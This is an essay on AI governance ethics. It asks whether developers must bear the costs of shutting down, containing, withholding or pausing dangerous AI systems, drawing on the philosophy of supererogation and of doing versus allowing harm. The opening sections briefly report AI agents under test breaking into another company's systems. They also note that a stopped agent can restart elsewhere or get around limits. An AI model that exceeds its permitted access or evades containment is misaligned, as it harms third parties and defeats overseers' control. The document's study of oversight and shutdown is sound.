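# Whether costly shutdown or containment of powerful AI systems is obligatory or optional

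## What it means to stop an AI system, and what a stop costs

Developers who think an AI system is dangerous can stop it by switching it off, restricting what it does, keeping it from the public or halting its training. Each of these measures causes losses. The company loses revenue on a product that may have cost it billions, and people who would have used the system go without its benefits. The ethical question is who must accept such losses, and when. A developer or government that lets a dangerous system run may be doing wrong, or may only be declining to do more than duty requires. Some stops may also wrong the people who bear the losses.

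The question became practical in 2026. In July, OpenAI was testing AI agents (systems that use software tools to carry out tasks on their own) when the agents broke into another company's systems. *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (DW, 2026) reports that two members of the US Congress responded with a bill on shutting such AI systems down. Developers paused some of their own work that year, and a government order led one of them to withdraw two models.

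### Shutdown, containment, withholding and pauses

A shutdown switches off the computers running an AI model, and the developer can usually reverse it. The model itself is a large file of numbers, called weights, and the company can start the system again as long as it keeps that file. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), the U.S. House bill that followed the July break-in and has not become law, would require a company under a stop order to preserve the weights.

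Stopping an AI system is less reversible for everyone else. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how societies halt dangerous machines, lists six places where someone can interrupt an agent, from the model itself, through the servers and the links to outside tools, down to the power supply. Interrupting the agent at any one of these places leaves something running. If someone cuts off the model, the program around it may still carry out instructions the model has already issued. Someone can also restart the program elsewhere after its server is shut down. No interruption recalls a message the agent has sent or a payment it has made.

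A shutdown also hurts people who have come to rely on the system. California's S.B. 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", covering the training of a model, the model itself and every derivative under their control, but also to take into account the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure. Perez compares this to a chemical plant, where cutting the power abruptly can release the gas that the operators meant to contain. A hasty shutdown of an AI system that runs something important could also cause harm, which would then count against the shutdown.

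Containment keeps a system in use but limits what it can reach or who can use it. Anthropic did both when it released a new class of model in June 2026. As Perez recounts, the company relaxed some of the safeguards on one version and gave it only to a few organisations that defend computer networks or run infrastructure. On the public version, classifiers (filters that sort incoming requests) diverted questions about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. Google imposed a much narrower limit in February 2024, when it paused Gemini's generation of images of people and left the rest of the product alone. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) treats that pause as a small-scale example of restricting access in an emergency.

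Containment is usually the kind of stop that sacrifices the least and is easiest to undo, because the developer gives up only the restricted uses and can lift a filter without rebuilding anything. It also leaves the most danger in place, since a limit works only until somebody, or the system itself, finds a way around it. The AI Kill Switch Act would have the Secretary of Homeland Security consider a graduated set of measures: slowing a system down, disabling one capability, suspending it, shutting it down, or moving whatever depends on it to a backup or an earlier version. How much is lost in a stop depends largely on how precisely a company can restrict its system. The government order of June 2026 barred only foreign nationals from Anthropic's two models, but Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

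(Emergency planners use the word in another sense. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), containment is the step that arrests an incident already under way, by cutting a runaway system off from the infrastructure it needs. The system may survive, provided it can no longer operate freely. That is closer to a shutdown than to a limit on a product still in service.)

Withholding means not releasing a system that the developer has already built. The money for training is spent whatever the company decides, so the loss from withholding is the future profit and the value that users would have had. Withholding is less disruptive than shutting down the same system a year after release, because users have not yet arranged their work around it. The company can end it at any time by releasing the model, but it cannot always reverse a release. Once a developer has published a model's weights,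 anybody may hold a copy, and the developer cannot recall those copies. This favours withholding while doubts remain, but only to a limited extent, because the benefits lost during the wait cannot be recovered either.

A pause in training interrupts the development of a system. Developers save copies of a model during training, so they can usually resume where they left off. The loss is harder to estimate than in the other cases, because the finished model does not exist yet and nobody knows exactly what it could have done. The visible losses are idle chips and a shrinking lead over competitors. Pauses also vary enormously in scale. One company may suspend a single training run for two weeks, whereas *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), written for a research nonprofit that regards human extinction as a likely result of the present course, argues for a "Halt", a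 worldwide moratorium on developing and deploying the most capable systems until the field has justified confidence that it can safely continue. The paper says this might take decades and counts slower benefits from AI among the drawbacks.

Barnett and Scher also distinguish the Halt from what they call an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional machinery for halting on demand. The same distinction applies to a single company. Stopping a system usually costs far more than maintaining the ability to stop it, and a developer might owe the public that ability without ever being obliged to use it. Perez's review of recorded AI harms includes 35 incidents in which nobody stopped a highly autonomous system because they lacked the means or the authority, although a stop was possible in principle. In 30 of them, someone would first have had to build the technology to stop it. Most of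 those 30 involved vehicles or robots, so they are weak evidence about software agents, but they do show that a person who ought to stop a machine may have no means of doing so.

### Four verdicts on a stop

A stop is *obligatory* if it is wrong not to carry it out, *forbidden* if it is wrong to carry it out, and *optional* if both stopping and not stopping are permissible. An optional stop is *supererogatory* if it is morally better than some other permissible course. The word comes from the Latin for paying out more than is due, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces it to the parable of the Good Samaritan in the Latin New Testament. Philosophers disagree about whether any acts are supererogatory, and if so why.

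Every supererogatory stop is optional, but some optional stops are not supererogatory. Suppose a developer withholds a model because of a slight danger, and users lose about as much good as the public avoids in harm. If withholding and releasing the model are both permissible, the stop is optional but not especially admirable. Suppose instead that the developer gives up a large profit to spare strangers a small risk, at little loss to anyone else. If it was free to do otherwise, the stop looks supererogatory. A stop can also be forbidden. For example, a company might switch off, without warning, a system that hospitals depend on to set drug doses, in order to avert some minor misuse elsewhere.

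If a company was obligated to stop an AI system and didn't, the people it endangered have a complaint against it, and perhaps a legal claim. If stopping would have been supererogatory, they can regret that the company didn't stop, and would have had reason to thank it if it had, but they have no complaint. Much of the argument about costly stops is over which of these responses is appropriate, and it gets confused when one side hears "the company need not stop" as "it would be no better if the company stopped".

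"The company need not stop" is ambiguous in another way. It may mean that the company had a duty to stop but something else outweighed it, or that there was never any such duty. Someone who misses a lunch appointment to drive an injured stranger to hospital acts rightly but still owes the friend a phone call, which they wouldn't owe if they had made no appointment. Similarly, a developer whose duty to withhold is outweighed by an enormous cost still has obligations. It should presumably warn the people at risk, spend money on safeguards that fall short of a stop, and perhaps set aside funds for compensation. None of this follows if the danger was always too slight to create a duty.

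The two cases also differ in what happens when the cost of stopping falls sharply. If engineers find a cheap filter that does the same job, for example, a duty that only the cost was holding back now applies in full. But where there was no duty, the lower cost does not create one; only a change in the danger, or in what the developer has done or promised, could do that. So a company that defends a release by pointing to the expense accepts, perhaps without realising it, that there was a duty for the expense to outweigh, and that it must reconsider whenever the expense falls.

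### A running example

An invented case makes the disagreements easier to compare. A company has built a model and must decide whether to release it. Withholding the model would cost the company $1 billion in profit and users $2 billion in value beyond what they would have paid, for a total of $3 billion. Releasing it would carry a 1 in 10,000 chance of an accident that kills one million people. Withholding it would remove that chance entirely, no competitor is about to release something similar, and users would lose money and convenience but not lives. The figures are round numbers chosen so that the theories give different answers.

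The usual way of comparing the two sides begins by multiplying the chance of the accident by the number of deaths:

1/10,000 × 1,000,000 deaths = 100 expected deaths

The 100 expected deaths are a statistical average. This release will most likely kill nobody, but it has a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing a million people. If 10,000 companies each took the same risk, there would be about one accident on average, causing a million deaths, or 100 per release.

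Setting deaths against dollars takes a further step, and governments have a standard device for it, the *value of a statistical life*. This is the sum that policymakers use to value the prevention of one expected death. The EPA's *Mortality Risk Valuation*, an explanation by the US Environmental Protection Agency, derives it from what people will pay for small reductions in their own risk. Imagine 100,000 people, each willing to pay $100 to lower the chance of dying in the coming year by 1 in 100,000. Together they would pay $10 million, and on average one fewer of them would die. The agency adds that this is no estimate of what anybody would pay to save a particular person from certain death. At $10 million each, the 100 expected deaths come to

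100 × $10 million = $1 billion

and withholding, at $3 billion, costs three times the expected harm that it prevents. Put another way, the company and its users would be paying $30 million for each expected death averted.

Ten million dollars per life is somewhat low today. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) gives $14.2 million for analyses with a 2025 base year; the department's figure was last near $10 million in 2016 and 2017. The higher value raises the expected harm to $1.42 billion, but withholding still costs a little over twice that. The probability matters far more. At $10 million per life, a probability of 1 in 1,000 makes the expected harm $10 billion, well above the cost of withholding. At 1 in 100,000 the expected harm is $100 million, and withholding costs thirty times as much as it saves.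 A real developer would find it hard to estimate such a probability to within a factor of ten, and an error that large can reverse the answer in this example.

The method may also not suit this case. The value of a statistical life comes from people's attitudes to small risks to themselves. If the million victims were equally likely to be anyone among the world's eight billion people, the release would add a 1 in 80 million risk for each person, which at $10 million a life is worth about 12 cents. Most people take larger risks every day. But road accidents are mostly independent of one another, whereas the release would kill either a million people or none, and the multiplication treats these two patterns alike.

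Even people who accept the arithmetic will disagree about what the company should do. Someone who thinks we should always do what has the best expected balance of good over bad will say that withholding wastes $2 billion on balance, and so is forbidden. Someone who thinks a company may not expose strangers to a chance of mass death for gain without their consent will say that withholding is obligatory even if it costs three times the expected harm, and probably even at thirty times. Others will say that the company may protect its billion, but deserves credit if it gives the money up. They would disagree less if the ratio of cost to harm were much lower or much higher. At a cost of $300 million, the first person would join the second in demanding a stop, and at $3 trillion hardly anybody would insist on one.

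The ratio also depends on adding the company's loss to its users' loss. The company itself loses $1 billion, which equals the expected harm. Users, who don't decide whether to release the model, lose the other $2 billion.

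## When a high cost makes a good act optional

The company in the running example could defend a release by pointing to the $1 billion it would lose by withholding. People often accept similar defences from individuals. Hardly anyone thinks you must give up a kidney or a career for a stranger, even if the stranger would gain more than you lose. Philosophers have worked out this defence for cases where one person decides how much to suffer for another. Whether it also applies to a company depends on why it works for individuals.

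### Heroes and drowning children

J. O. Urmson opened the modern debate in "Saints and Heroes" (1958) with a soldier who throws himself on a live grenade to save the people around him. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supererogation* (2002), philosophers then usually had no separate class for such acts, and Urmson wanted to add one. In a critical essay also titled *Saints and Heroes* (1982), Pybus describes Urmson's idea of duty as a minimum that people need from one another to live together and can demand like a debt. Urmson also had a practical reason to keep this minimum low, which was that most people would break a moral code that demanded heroism from everyone, and they might then take its ordinary demands less seriously.

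Peter Singer, by contrast, argued in 1972 that help can be obligatory even at a high cost. If you pass a child drowning in a pond, and saving the child would ruin your new shoes, almost everybody agrees that you must do it. Singer argued that distance makes no moral difference, so people in rich countries owe the same help to strangers overseas, and must keep giving until another gift would hurt them as much as it helped the recipient. Many readers agree about the pond but reject the conclusion. Their *demandingness objection* is that a moral theory must be mistaken if it requires people to give up that much of their lives.

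The two cases are easy to reconcile if an enormous cost removes the duty to save a life but a small cost doesn't. John Rawls described supererogatory acts roughly this way, as acts that would normally be duties if they did not involve loss or risk for the person doing them. But this doesn't explain why the cost should matter so much. If the soldier's death saves five people, the outcome is better than if he stays where he is, so we still need a reason why he isn't obliged to sacrifice himself.

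### The case that the best act is always required

Some philosophers answer that he is obliged. If an act is the best one available, the reasons for it outweigh the reasons for anything else, and it is hard to see what could justify doing something else. Fritts and Miller, in *Must We Be Perfect?*, defend this conclusion without assuming utilitarianism. They argue that the main moral theories have no natural place for acts beyond duty. For Kant, an act has moral worth only if the agent does it from duty, so an act beyond duty cannot have more worth than a dutiful one. Fritts and Miller see the same problem for rule utilitarians, who tell people to follow the rules with the best consequences. Suppose the rule requires Mary to give 20 percent of her income to charity, because people who give more grow resentful and stop. If Mary would do the same, giving more does harm. If she wouldn't, the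 reason for the limit doesn't apply to her, and she ought to give more. If she must follow the rule regardless, giving more breaks it.

Fritts and Miller can still say that some wrong acts are much better than others. On this view, a donor who gives to a good charity instead of the best one has done something good, but less than they should have. Likewise, a developer that restricts a model it ought to have withheld deserves some credit for restricting it.

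One reply is that "ought" has two uses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts "you ought to see the Caravaggio exhibition", which is a recommendation, with "you ought to attend the next faculty meeting", which may be an order. If an act would be best, it is worth recommending, but it takes more to show that a particular person owes it to others. Fritts and Miller gain a simpler theory by rejecting this distinction, but they have to say that the soldier who stays where he is acts wrongly. They could add that he deserves little blame, since terror is a good excuse. A board that approved a release after months of deliberation would not have that excuse.

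In *Three Paradoxes of Supererogation*, Muñoz gives a more detailed reply. He rejects the idea that acts need only be "good enough", because it would also excuse pointless failures. If saving one person is good enough, you could save only one even when saving two would require no greater sacrifice. He proposes instead that what we must do depends on both reasons and prerogatives. Reasons count in favour of acts and can make them obligatory. Prerogatives can justify an act that would otherwise be wrong, but they don't make it better. The soldier has most reason to fall on the grenade and a strong prerogative not to, so both choices are permissible, but falling on it is better. I think this is the right structure for the cases above, though it leaves open how strong a prerogative is and who has one.

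### How far a prerogative stretches

Samuel Scheffler gave the prerogative a measurable form in *The Rejection of Consequentialism* (1982). He proposed that each person may count their own losses at some multiple of what those losses would count for in an impartial sum. Call the multiple M. In the running example, a company with such a prerogative must withhold the model when

expected harm > users' loss + M × company's loss

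The users' loss is $2 billion and the company's is $1 billion. Suppose the chance of the accident is 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 10,000, so that the expected harm is $10 billion. If M is 1, the right-hand side is $3 billion and the company must withhold. If M is 10, it is $12 billion and the company may release. Withholding would still be better, but the company's own loss makes it supererogatory rather than a duty.

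At the original 1 in 10,000 chance of an accident, the users' loss alone exceeds the expected harm of $1 billion, so the company needs no prerogative to justify releasing the system. Anyone who would praise the company for giving up its own $1 billion must think the accident is worse than the expected-harm figure suggests, perhaps because it would kill so many people at once.

The company must also be free not to apply the multiplier. Zimmerman (1993), in *Supererogation and Doing the Best One Can*, considers a theory on which people must do whatever has the most value, with extra weight given to their own projects. If buying an expensive CD player has slightly more value than giving to charity once that weight is included, giving to charity is wrong. Likewise, a compulsory multiplier of 10 would forbid the company to withhold at 1 in 1,000, since 12 is more than 10. Scheffler's multiplier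 is optional, so the company may decline to apply it.

Shelly Kagan objected that a prerogative of this kind permits too much. If you may let a stranger die to keep a sum of money, the same multiplier lets you kill a stranger to get that sum, because your gain and the stranger's loss are the same in both cases. Suppose a charity can save a life for $5,000, and you may keep the money instead. If a life is valued at $10 million, you are counting your own interests at 2,000 times their impartial weight. The same multiplier would let the company in the running example release the model even if the chance of killing a million people is 1 in 5.

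Defenders of prerogatives usually respond by adding a separate rule against harming people, which a prerogative cannot override. You may keep your $5,000 but not kill for it. This reply is plausible, but it makes the prerogative much less useful to a developer. A company that releases a dangerous model exposes people to a danger it created, and most people think those who create a danger have stricter duties than bystanders do.

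### Deciding without knowing one's duty

A developer may not know whether its prerogative stretches far enough to cover a release. Tarsney (2018), in *Rejecting Supererogationism*, argues that for someone in this position the doubt can be enough to settle the matter. His example is a person choosing between a $500 television and a $500 gift to charity, who is sure that giving is either obligatory or supererogatory and thinks it is probably supererogatory. Tarsney concludes that it would be irrational to buy the television. For a developer facing the 1 in 1,000 risk, the argument runs as follows:

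1. The developer is certain that withholding is either obligatory or supererogatory, and therefore that releasing is either forbidden or merely permissible.
2. If withholding is obligatory, the developer has more reason to withhold than to release.
3. If withholding is supererogatory, the developer still has at least as much reason, all things considered, to withhold as to release.
4. If one option has more reason behind it on some of the moral views a person finds credible, and at least as much on all the others, it is irrational to choose the alternative.
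5. So it is irrational for the developer to release the model.

The conclusion holds even if the developer is 95 percent sure that it has no duty to withhold the model, because releasing it carries some risk of acting wrongly and withholding it carries none. Tarsney's claim is about rationality, though, so if withholding really is supererogatory, a developer that releases the model has acted unreasonably but wronged nobody.

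The third premise fails if the reasons on each side are too different to compare. Tarsney replies that people compare such reasons all the time, as when they judge that a child's life matters more than a pair of shoes. He adds that if a donor's own interests were an equal match for the good she does, we might think her slightly foolish for giving away 5 percent of her pay, but in fact we admire her. This is convincing for modest gifts, but he concedes that a person who gives up everything for any needy stranger may be acting against the balance of reasons. A company whose survival depends on one model is closer to that case than to the donor's.

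Tarsney also cannot loosen the fourth premise to allow for options that cannot be compared, because of a problem he takes from the philosopher William MacAskill. Suppose you find three moral views credible. On the first, A is better than B, and C is comparable to neither. On the second, B is better than C, and A is comparable to neither. On the third, C is better than A, and B is comparable to neither. If you rank each pair using only the views that compare them, you must prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, so your preferences are circular.

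Other critics find the fourth premise too demanding, since in practice it removes most of the freedom that supererogation was meant to protect. Tarsney answers that morality may have to make allowances for human weakness but that standards of consistent reasoning need not. Horton and Ross, in *Evaluative Uncertainty and Permissible Preference*, count the loss of supererogation as a defect in the leading theories of choice under moral uncertainty. On their alternative, an option is permissible if it has the highest expected utility given preferences the person may permissibly have. This seems to leave room for a developer to release its system, provided the developer may permissibly care more about its own losses than about equal losses to strangers.

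Someone could also be fairly confident that people may always do what is best for themselves, as long as they break no rule against harming, lying and the like. If that view is probably true, the fourth premise is probably false. Tarsney's best answer is that some principles of rationality must bind people whether or not they believe them. Otherwise, someone unsure of a principle would need a further principle for handling that doubt, and so on without end.

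For a developer, however, the first premise is the weakest. Tarsney points out that utilitarianism turns almost every choice into a duty, so anyone who gives it any credence will see some risk of wrongdoing in an act that fails to maximise the good. In the original example, utilitarianism forbids withholding, so a developer that takes it even slightly seriously cannot be certain that withholding is permissible, and the argument does not apply. At 1 in 1,000, utilitarianism favours withholding, and this obstacle disappears. But a developer may also have obligations to its investors and to customers it has promised the model, while the person with $500 to spend usually has no such competing duties.

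The developer could also release the model and give the profit away. If saving a life costs $5,000, donating $1 billion would save 200,000 people, while the release would cause 1,000 expected deaths. Many people would deny that rescuing some people makes it permissible for a company to endanger others. Still, it is hard to be *certain* that withholding the model is better than releasing it and donating the profit.

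Without certainty, the developer has to weigh the risk that withholding is wrong against the risk that releasing is wrong. Suppose it thinks there is a 30 percent chance that withholding is obligatory and a 1 percent chance that it is forbidden. Withholding is then the safer choice unless wrongly withholding would be at least thirty times as serious as wrongly releasing. This argument is weaker than Tarsney's because it requires comparing how serious wrongs are across moral theories, but a real developer is more likely to be able to use it.

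### Paying for a pause and wasting it

A prerogative may excuse someone from making a sacrifice without excusing them from using it well if they do make it. Joe Horton raised this problem in 2017 with a case in which you can save one child or two, but either way you lose your arms. As Pummer (2019) explains in *All or Nothing, but If Not All, Next Best or Nothing*, you may do nothing because the sacrifice is so great, but it would be wrong to save only one child, because saving both requires no greater sacrifice. It then seems to follow that if you aren't going to save both, you ought to save neither, which is absurd.

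Suppose a company can pause a dangerous project, at a cost of $1 billion to itself and $2 billion to its users. If its staff spend the pause finding and repairing the fault, they prevent 1,000 expected deaths. If most of the staff are left on other work, the pause prevents 500. The company loses the same amount either way. Assume that its prerogative is strong enough to permit it not to pause at all.

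Muñoz solves Horton's case by giving each option two scores. The numbers are only illustrative, and they suit the pause equally well.

| | Save nobody (no pause) | Save one (wasted pause) | Save both (well-run pause) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons | 1 | 5 | 10 |
| Prerogative | 10 | 0 | 0 |

An option is wrong if the reasons for some alternative outweigh its own reasons and prerogative together. Saving both children scores 10, which does not outweigh the 11 for saving nobody but does outweigh the 5 for saving one. Likewise, the wasted pause is wrong and carrying on is permissible, even though the wasted pause is better. Muñoz accepts this result and gives up the assumption that a wrong act is always worse than a permissible one. Gordon-Solmon (2020) reaches a similar verdict about the rescue. The prerogative allows the rescuer to protect her arms, and once she has given them up, she has nothing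 left to weigh against the second child's life.

Horton's own solution makes the duty depend on what the agent is willing to do. If you are willing to lose your arms to save one child, you can no longer cite that loss as a reason not to save the other too. Pummer objects that this gives selfish people less demanding duties. Between two companies facing the same danger, the one willing to accept the losses from a pause would have to pause properly, while the one that never considered accepting them could carry on. This would reward indifference and discourage companies from admitting they could afford to stop.

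Pummer prefers to say that if you aren't going to save both children, you may save one. Outsiders can then condemn a wasted pause without telling the company that it should not have paused. *Something Is Okay!* makes the stronger claim that we may go some way towards helping others without going all the way. This is more plausible when going further costs more, and hard to accept when the better pause would cost nothing extra. If a well-run pause would cost the company another $500 million, its prerogative might let it refuse the extra expense.

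The pause also differs from the rescue in that a badly run pause can be worse than no pause, while saving one child is always better than saving none. If the company's staff prevented only 100 expected deaths, a benefit valued at $1 billion, users would still lose $2 billion. A company that would run its pause this badly should not pause.

### Whether a company has a prerogative

The usual argument for prerogatives is that each person has their own life to lead, and morality should not require them to treat it merely as a resource for others, but a company has no such life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a related doubt about whether governments can act beyond duty, because they are impersonal institutions, incapable of altruism, and it is hard to see how one could sacrifice itself. Part of that doubt concerns governments' special role in doing justice, which companies do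 not share. The rest applies to companies too if a supererogatory act needs an altruistic motive. If the act only needs to be better than a permissible alternative, then stopping can be supererogatory whatever the company's motive, but we still need to explain why the alternative is permissible.

The explanation would have to depend on the people who bear the loss. Milton Friedman complained in 1970 that executives who spend company money on social causes are spending other people's money. An executive who withholds a profitable model is also giving up other people's money. So executives who cite the cost as a reason not to withhold it must show that those people would lose something a prerogative protects.

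For the owners, this depends on how widely the loss is spread. If a million shareholders split the $1 billion equally, each loses $1,000, which would seldom change anyone's plans. A founder with a tenth of the shares loses $100 million but may still be very rich. Employees can have a stronger claim. Someone who loses a job may also lose a home or the right to stay in the country, and a researcher may have spent years on the model. The company could reduce some of these losses by paying severance, which would weaken the case for releasing the model for the employees' sake.

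The $1 billion is also profit that the company hasn't made yet. Benn (2017), in *Supererogation, Optionality and Cost*, argues that giving up a gain can still be a cost. If you find £20 that you may keep and give £10 of it to charity, you have borne a cost, even though you are £10 richer than before. But Benn measures the cost of an act against the least costly *permissible* alternative. If releasing the model would be wrong, the company had no permissible way to earn the $1 billion, and withholding the model is only the minimum required of it. On this account, the company cannot use the lost profit to show that a release is permissible, because the lost profit counts as a cost only if a release is already permissible.

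If the company has no prerogative, its loss still matters because it falls on people, but it counts only dollar for dollar. The company must then withhold once the expected harm exceeds $3 billion, which means once the chance of the accident exceeds 3 in 10,000. If the company has a prerogative with a multiplier of 10, the threshold is 12 in 10,000. When the chance is between these thresholds, releasing is wrong on the first view, while on the second it is permissible and withholding would be admirable.

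A prerogative that belongs only to the people with a real claim to it makes much less difference. Say that $100 million of the loss falls on employees and counts ten times over, while the other $900 million falls on investors and counts once. In billions, the total is

2 + 0.9 + (10 × 0.1) = 3.9

and the company must withhold once the chance of the accident exceeds 3.9 in 10,000, barely above the figure for a company with no prerogative at all. To get much further, the company would have to show that its investors' losses deserve extra weight too, and for shareholders who lose $1,000 each that is difficult to believe.

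## Creating a danger and failing to prevent one

Someone who saves a drowning child did not put the child in the water, whereas a company that releases a dangerous model makes the danger itself. The main argument that such a company must stop is as follows:

1. A developer that releases a dangerous system, or keeps one running, imposes a risk on other people. It does not merely fail to rescue them.
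2. People must bear far higher costs to avoid harming others than to help them.
3. The risk is serious, and the people who bear it have not consented to it.
4. So the developer must stop the system, even at a high cost.

If this is right, the company in the running example may have to withhold its model even though withholding costs three times the expected harm. A prerogative would be little help to the company, because on most accounts it does not extend to harming people.

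The argument also assumes that the rule against harming people covers acts that only might harm them, because its first premise is about a risk of harm and its second is about harm itself. This assumption is easy to accept in general, since a drunk driver who gets home safely has still done wrong, but it leaves open how strict the rule is when the chance of harm is small.

### Why harming is harder to justify

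The philosopher Fiona Woollard has written the fullest recent defence of the second premise. *Fiona Woollard, Doing and Allowing Harm*, a review of her book on the subject, illustrates the premise with an example. You may let a child drown in a pond if attempting a rescue would kill you, but you may not push a child into the pond to save your own life, even though the child dies and you survive in both cases.

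In *If This Is My Body*, Woollard explains the difference between harming and failing to help by what it means for something to belong to a person. Your body is hardly yours if other people may damage it whenever they gain more than you lose, or if you must let anyone who needs it use it. Protecting you from both requires a strict rule against harming people and a looser duty to help them. A company has no body to protect, so the case for excusing it from a rescue is weaker than for a person. The rule against harming still applies to it in full, because its victims' bodies belong to them no matter who does the damage.

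Jonathan Bennett denied that the distinction matters in itself, a view that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* discusses at length. He thought we judge killing more harshly because it is usually easy to avoid killing someone and often hard to save someone. Where the two are equally hard, he saw no moral difference. On this view, a developer that would lose $3 billion by withholding its model has no stricter duty than a bystander who could prevent the same accident for $3 billion. The second premise would then fail in exactly the cases where a stop is expensive. But the pond is a counterexample to Bennett's view. In both versions you would have to give up your life to avoid the child's death, and most people still judge the two versions differently.

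Barry and Øverland, in *Responding to Global Poverty*, argue that we need to bear only moderate costs to help a stranger in severe need, even if nobody else can help. They expect more of people who contributed to the stranger's plight, either by doing harm or by enabling it. Woollard (2019), in *Barry and Øverland on doing, allowing, and enabling harm*, sets out their examples. If Sue pushes a cart down a hill and it injures Bill, she does harm. If the cart is already rolling and she doesn't put a rock in its way, she allows harm. If she removes a rock that would have stopped it, she enables harm. Barry and Øverland think she must bear more to avoid enabling harm than to avoid allowing it, and more still to avoid doing it.

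They explain the ranking by saying that people who do or enable harm "give rise to cost", meaning that the victim would have been fine without them. Barry (2019), in *Harm, responsibility, and enforceability*, expresses this as the victim's complaint that the other person put them in this position. Sue also has more control over whether she gives rise to cost when she pushes the cart than when she removes the rock. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Responding to Global Poverty*, a review of the book, questions whether this explains the ranking, because we have to know how someone was causally involved before we can work out what cost they gave rise to. If so, the ranking depends on our judgements about cases like the carts. Barry, Lindauer and Øverland, in *Doing, Allowing, and Enabling Harm*, tested such judgements in three experiments and found that people treat enabling as a category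 of its own. When asked about compensation, people treated a culpable enabler more like someone who did the harm, and an innocent one more like a bystander. These findings about what people believe are some evidence for the ranking, but they don't prove it.

None of this establishes how much more weight to give deaths that a company risks causing than deaths it merely fails to prevent, but the argument does not require a very large multiple, let alone an absolute ban on imposing risk. If we treat the users' losses for now like the company's own, the company in the running example must withhold if the multiple is above 3, since withholding costs $3 billion and the expected harm is $1 billion. If the chance of an accident were 1 in 100,000, the multiple would have to be above 30.

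### Releasing a system and leaving it on

Of Barry and Øverland's examples, the one most like releasing a dangerous AI model involves a cart held at the top of a hill by a rock against its wheel. Sue removes the rock, and the cart rolls into Bill. They count this as doing harm because the cart was still until she acted. A developer that releases a dangerous model is in much the same position as Sue, except that it also built the model. A company that could spend $1 billion on defences against a rival's dangerous model, but doesn't, is like someone who only fails to stop a cart that is already rolling.

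Barry and Øverland describe the link between Sue and Bill as a physical process that transfers or releases energy. Woollard objects that this doesn't fit an online bank transfer or the passing of a law, although either can be part of an intact sequence that leads to harm. Her broader notion suits software better, since an AI system does most of its damage by sending messages and instructions.

A developer that weakens the safeguards on its own model creates a danger rather than merely failing to prevent one. Jeff McMahan argues that someone who withdraws protection merely allows harm if they provided the protection themselves and it needs their continuing effort, and a developer that turned off its own filters would seem to meet both conditions. But an executioner who opens a trapdoor under a man with a noose round his neck also removes a barrier, and he plainly kills the man. Samuel Rickless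 explains that nothing was threatening the man until the trapdoor opened. A model's filters likewise protect people from a danger that the developer created, so the threat begins when the developer removes them.

A developer that leaves a dangerous system on may be doing harm rather than merely allowing it, even though it takes no new action. Warren Quinn described a passenger who could stop a train before it hits someone tied to the track, but lets it run because he wants to reach his destination. Quinn thought that this passenger kills the person, because he is using the train's motion for his own purpose. If he had some other reason for not stopping the train, and wouldn't have minded someone else stopping it, he would only be letting the person die. A company that keeps a dangerous model running for the revenue resembles the first passenger. The company also has to keep paying for electricity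 and servers, and Philippa Foot counted sustaining a harmful process that would otherwise stop as doing harm.

The first premise is weakest when an AI agent causes harm through steps nobody asked it to take. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Woollard holds that the duties of people who design and use machines depend partly on norms and conventions that do not exist yet. Still, a developer that knew its agent might behave this way can't excuse itself by blaming the agent, just as a zookeeper who opens a tiger's cage can't blame the tiger.

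### The taxi at the bridge

In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström (2025) asks you to imagine sitting in a taxi with two family members. A bridge ahead has started to lift for a ship, and the driver offers to jump the gap. The jump would save five minutes but carry a 1 percent chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car. You would refuse. Häggström compares the driver with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who was then deciding whether to release GPT-5.

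Häggström notes three differences, and thinks they all make Altman's duty stricter than the driver's. Nobody has a reliable estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe, the stakes are far greater, and the driver at least asked his passengers, whereas Altman has asked hardly any of the eight billion people he may be endangering. The first two support Häggström's argument less than they seem to. An unknown probability might be lower than 1 percent, so the uncertainty favours caution only if developers have to prove that their systems are safe, as Häggström believes they do. And the potential benefits are greater too, because a useful model does much more good than saving five minutes.

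The size of the risk to each person also matters. At $10 million per life, avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth about $100,000, if a figure based on small risks applies to one this large. Nobody would pay that to save five minutes, so the passengers lose far more from the jump than they gain. In the running example, the risk is spread over the whole world and comes to 1 in 80 million per person, 800,000 times smaller than the passengers' risk. If a taxi driver took a risk that small to save time, without asking, hardly any passengers would complain. The taxi case supports a strict duty to stop when each person faces a substantial chance of death. Häggström thinks we do face one, since he puts the current risk of extinction from AI in double-digit percentages. But the taxi case doesn't show that the company in the running example must withhold its model.

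Consent is the third difference, and the hardest to handle. Patients can refuse a treatment after a doctor has explained it to them. Häggström draws on the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson to explain why this doesn't transfer to large projects. If everyone exposed to a project's risks could veto it, one refusal would end it, and almost no large project could go ahead. But if individuals cannot opt out, Hansson thinks it is wrong to call the arrangement informed consent.

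Häggström accepts that the medical model doesn't fit, but he still thinks companies need the public's collective consent. He says this would require elections in which AI risk was a central issue and voters understood it. Collective consent differs from medical consent because a majority can accept a risk on behalf of people who reject it. In the running example, an American election would also leave out most of the people at risk. The third premise is easier to defend if it is narrowed to the claim that nobody with authority to refuse on the public's behalf has had the chance to do so. On that version, the company must withhold its model until a body with that authority has decided, which may be a much smaller sacrifice than withholding it permanently.

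### Risks that everyone takes

Nearly everything we do puts somebody at some risk. Häggström points out that even crossing a street has a tiny chance of setting off a global catastrophe, much as a wrong turn in Sarajevo in 1914 helped start a world war. If the rule against harming people covered every such chance, it would forbid almost everything. Andreas Mogensen and William MacAskill use this problem to object to the distinction between doing and allowing harm. Almost any act will eventually cause some unforeseeable harm, so if doing harm is much harder to justify than allowing it, we should apparently do as little as possible.

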